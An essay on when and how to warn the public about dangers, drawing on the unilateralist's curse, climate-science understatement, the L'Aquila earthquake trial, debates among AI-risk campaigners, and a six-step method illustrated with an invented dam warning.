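Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what can go wrong when several people could each release the same information. Suppose ten scientists independently discover an easy way to make a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would help people who work on defences, but would do more harm than good overall. Each scientist wants what is best for everyone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that publication is safe. The chance that at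 least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With 30 scientists, the chance that at least one discloses would be 96%. None of them has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. Any one of them can end the secrecy by speaking, so the most optimistic scientist decides for all of them.

If the ten voted, at least six would have to make the same mistake before a majority favoured publishing. The chance of that is about 1 in 7,000 if they reach their views independently and don't all rely on the same faulty study. Even letting the tallest person decide, an example Bostrom and colleagues discuss, would bring the risk back down to 10%. Scientists who can't safely consult each other can still consider that if nine equally well-informed people would keep quiet, the one who favours publishing has probably overlooked something.

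The hydrogen bomb is a historical example. Bostrom and colleagues say that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and decided to publish it because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. The US government sued to stop them but dropped the case in 1979 after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. It is hard to say whether publication did any harm, but the government could not keep the secret by stopping one publisher.

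The unilateralist's curse applies to secret, hazardous details that one person can irreversibly release. It doesn't apply to a general warning that a known volcano may erupt or that AI may be dangerous, because people have already heard of the danger, so no single speaker decides whether they do. Published technical details fall in between. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that each new citation makes dangerous details easier to find, and for that reason it omits references for some of its examples. Repeatedly discussing a known danger can also create an attention hazard by drawing the interest of people who might exploit it, as may have happened with al-Qaeda.

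Requiring everyone to agree can suppress a good warning. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block a decision. If ten experts must all agree before their committee issues a justified warning, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the committee has a 65% chance of issuing nothing.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They concede that history may not support it, since mavericks brought about much progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends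 and the threat of lawsuits. It argues that opponents of a disclosure should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule. This objection is strong for ordinary warnings, because experts who fear blame already say too little, but weaker in biology, where scientists win prizes for publishing first.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Keeping quiet about a danger or playing it down can do harm too. Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to choose the less alarming of the possible conclusions, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out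 any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models couldn't calculate it reliably. The report stated this, but anyone who saw only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

Brysse and colleagues think that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming results because their profession values restraint, and that attacks from critics have the same effect. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Severe ozone loss did occur over the Arctic in the winter of 2010–11.

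Climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, says these examples show a preference for things scientists can calculate, not a fear of drama. He also points to researchers who confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. A colleague who commented on his post thought such people were exceptions, since scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule and public attacks.

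The record doesn't settle what motivated the scientists. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite cover much of the same data, so some underestimates are counted more than once, and the IPCC's first report predicted more warming and faster sea level rise than occurred. But the motive makes little difference to someone planning a sea wall. If scientists leave a danger out of a figure because they can't calculate it, they need to say so as prominently as they state the figure.

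### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials in Italy went further than understatement. By March 2009, small tremors had shaken the town of L'Aquila for months, and a technician at a nearby physics laboratory had been predicting strong earthquakes. According to an interview with the seismologist Thomas Jordan on Public Radio East (2012), these predictions caused "quite a bit of panic". *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent a group of experts to the town. In a telephone call, he described their meeting as a "media operation" to reassure the public and shut the technician up.

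Before the meeting on 31 March, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a journalist that the tremors were a good sign, because they released energy and made a large earthquake less likely. Most scientists reject this idea, but the prosecutor said none of the experts objected when it came up at the meeting. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Many witnesses later testified that De Bernardinis's words had persuaded their relatives to stay indoors that night.

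In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 appeal judges acquitted the six, cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and, as Mackinnon (2014) reports, suspended it. Italy's supreme court upheld the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in November 2015. The only conviction that survived was therefore that of the official who had told the public not to worry, although people often describe the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

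The experts' acquittal does not mean they communicated well. Jordan told Live Science, in *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk*, that they "got snookered into answering a simple yes or no question" about whether a large earthquake was coming. The appeal judges accepted the experts' view that the tremors had not changed the risk, but many seismologists think such tremors can raise it. The experts could have said that a large earthquake was somewhat more likely than usual but still unlikely in any given week, and that people in weak buildings should go outside after a strong shock. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey agreed with the acquittals, but told Physics World, in *L’Aquila verdict quashed*, that seismologists must take responsibility for how they communicate their findings.

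The technician's falsely certain predictions also did harm, because they tempted officials to respond in the same way. The trial may also have made honest warnings harder to get. Scienza in rete reports that many Italian seismologists have since changed how they present their findings, partly out of fear.

### Weighing the cost of being wrong

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, must consider what will happen if they are wrong. In a passage that Price quotes, she compares an emergency room with a criminal court. The emergency room treats many people who aren't having heart attacks in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while the court lets some guilty people go in order to convict as few innocent people as possible. Douglas decides against excusing scientists from this responsibility, since even an ordinary driver can face charges for recklessness.

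The obvious objection is that scientists' values would then distort their findings. An environmentalist and a mining executive could report different results from the same data, and nobody else could tell how much of the difference was politics. To avoid this, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1956 that scientists should report only how probable something is and let others decide whether that is probable enough to act on.

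Douglas replies that scientists have to make such choices before they have a probability to report. Pathologists who studied whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat livers showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risked exaggerating the danger, and leaving them out risked hiding it. The IPCC made a similar choice when it left the faster ice flow out of its range. Douglas argues that scientists may demand more or less evidence depending on the harm a mistake would do, but may not treat their wishes as evidence, for example by concluding that a chemical is safe because they hope it is.

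Outsiders can't easily check whether scientists respect this limit, because they can't see why a pathologist called a slide a tumour. Publishing the tumour count both with and without the doubtful slides would let readers judge. Jeffrey's advice works most of the time for someone addressing the public. If speakers give their estimate of the danger separately from their view of what to do, listeners with different values can still use the estimate.

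### Candour and strategy among AI campaigners

People who worry about AI also disagree about how much of their view to reveal. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture criticised colleagues who wanted AI development to stop but publicly supported milder measures because a halt seemed impossible. They argued that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true. The strategy may also be self-defeating, because politicians will go on thinking a halt is impossible if the experts who want one never say so.

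Others answered that asking for a modest law is not lying, just as a union is not lying when it asks for a 5% raise but would prefer 10%. Some moderates also meant what they said. That same month, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that company promises to pause at set thresholds were a better way to get a pause than an open-ended demand for one. Neither strategy has worked very well since. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and no government has imposed a halt.

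Blunt campaigners sometimes say they help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. A moderate group gained support when another group in the same movement used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the other group made more extreme demands. This is some evidence that calling for a total ban on AI would not make licensing look more moderate, although neither experiment was about AI.

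Schmidt's more general objection to adjusting one's message for effect is that nobody knows what the effect will be. He can think of cases where bold statements made new policies possible and others where they provoked a backlash. If the effects are this uncertain, the harm of misleading people should usually be the deciding factor, because listeners who find out will trust the speaker less.

Even candid speakers have to choose which facts to present first and which policy to ask for, and they can use the evidence on wording to do so. They have gone too far if a listener who later learned their private view would feel misled. By this test, a campaigner who wants a ban can ask for licensing, as long as they admit to wanting the ban when asked. An executive who is privately afraid fails the test by telling the press that everything is under control.

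### Six steps for a public warning

A person who has decided to speak can avoid most of these problems by taking six steps.

1. Describe the event and give its probability, the period it covers and the basis for the estimate. Officials can then compare the danger with the cost of acting, and the warning won't look false just because an unlikely event didn't happen. The description matters because listeners may not share the speaker's definitions. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that, on Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe could include a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. A range is often better than a single figure. In 1997 forecasters told Grand Forks, in North Dakota, to expect a record river level of 49 feet. *Lessons of the LʼAquila Lawsuit* says they meant to alarm people, but the public heard a reassuring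 message. The river reached 54 feet and flooded the city.

2. Say what would change your mind. This shows that the warning rests on evidence, and it gives you an honourable way to withdraw it. If NASA had said in 1992 that a warm end to the winter would prevent the ozone hole, its critics would have had less to attack.

3. Name the person who should act and the action you want. The experiments on frightening messages favour including a remedy, and a named official finds it harder to assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. If there is time, write to that person privately first and set a deadline for a reply.

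4. Disclose your interests, including any that would have made it easier to keep quiet. Listeners will look for a motive anyway, and a warning that costs the speaker something deserves more weight.

5. Withhold details that would help somebody cause the harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise considering how much information would help both good and bad actors, then releasing it in the way that puts the bad ones at the greatest disadvantage. This often means sending it only to the people who can fix the problem. Because of the unilateralist's curse, anyone who thinks a secret detail is safe to publish should first ask somebody qualified to disagree.

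6. Correct mistakes as publicly as you made them. A correction in a technical paper won't reach people who heard the original claim on television, as the collider case shows. Prompt corrections also limit the damage to other people who warn about the same danger.

### One warning, before and after

Suppose a retired engineer with a popular video channel is worried about a dam. The dam and the figures are invented. Her first draft reads:

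> Harrow Dam is going to collapse and wipe out the valley. The company knows and doesn't care. One person with a digger could bring it down tomorrow, and I'll show you exactly where. Share this before it's too late!

After following the six steps, she posts this instead:

> I think there is about a 5% chance, plausibly 1% to 10%, that Harrow Dam will fail in the next three years. This is my own estimate, based on the company's published figures, which show that twice as much water is leaking through the dam as in 2023. If an independent inspector finds the core sound, I'll lower my estimate to well under 1%. I'm asking the director of the state dam safety office to order an inspection and have the reservoir lowered by four metres until it's finished. I wrote to her on 3 March and have had no reply in 30 days. I worked for the company until 2021 and left on bad terms. I have told her office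 about one weak point that I won't describe here. I'll post her answer and correct any mistakes on this channel.

The director can use the second version to decide whether to act. Suppose a collapse would kill 400 people, and lowering the reservoir would prevent it at a cost of $3 million in lost electricity. If the risk of collapse is 5%, lowering the reservoir would save 20 lives on average, at $150,000 each. Even at 1%, it would save four, at $750,000 each, which is still less than American regulators are usually willing to spend to prevent a death.

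But the second version is longer and less exciting, so fewer people will share it, and many who do will shorten it. The engineer can therefore open with a sentence that is accurate on its own: "Harrow Dam has roughly a 1-in-20 chance of failing within three years, and the state should inspect it now."
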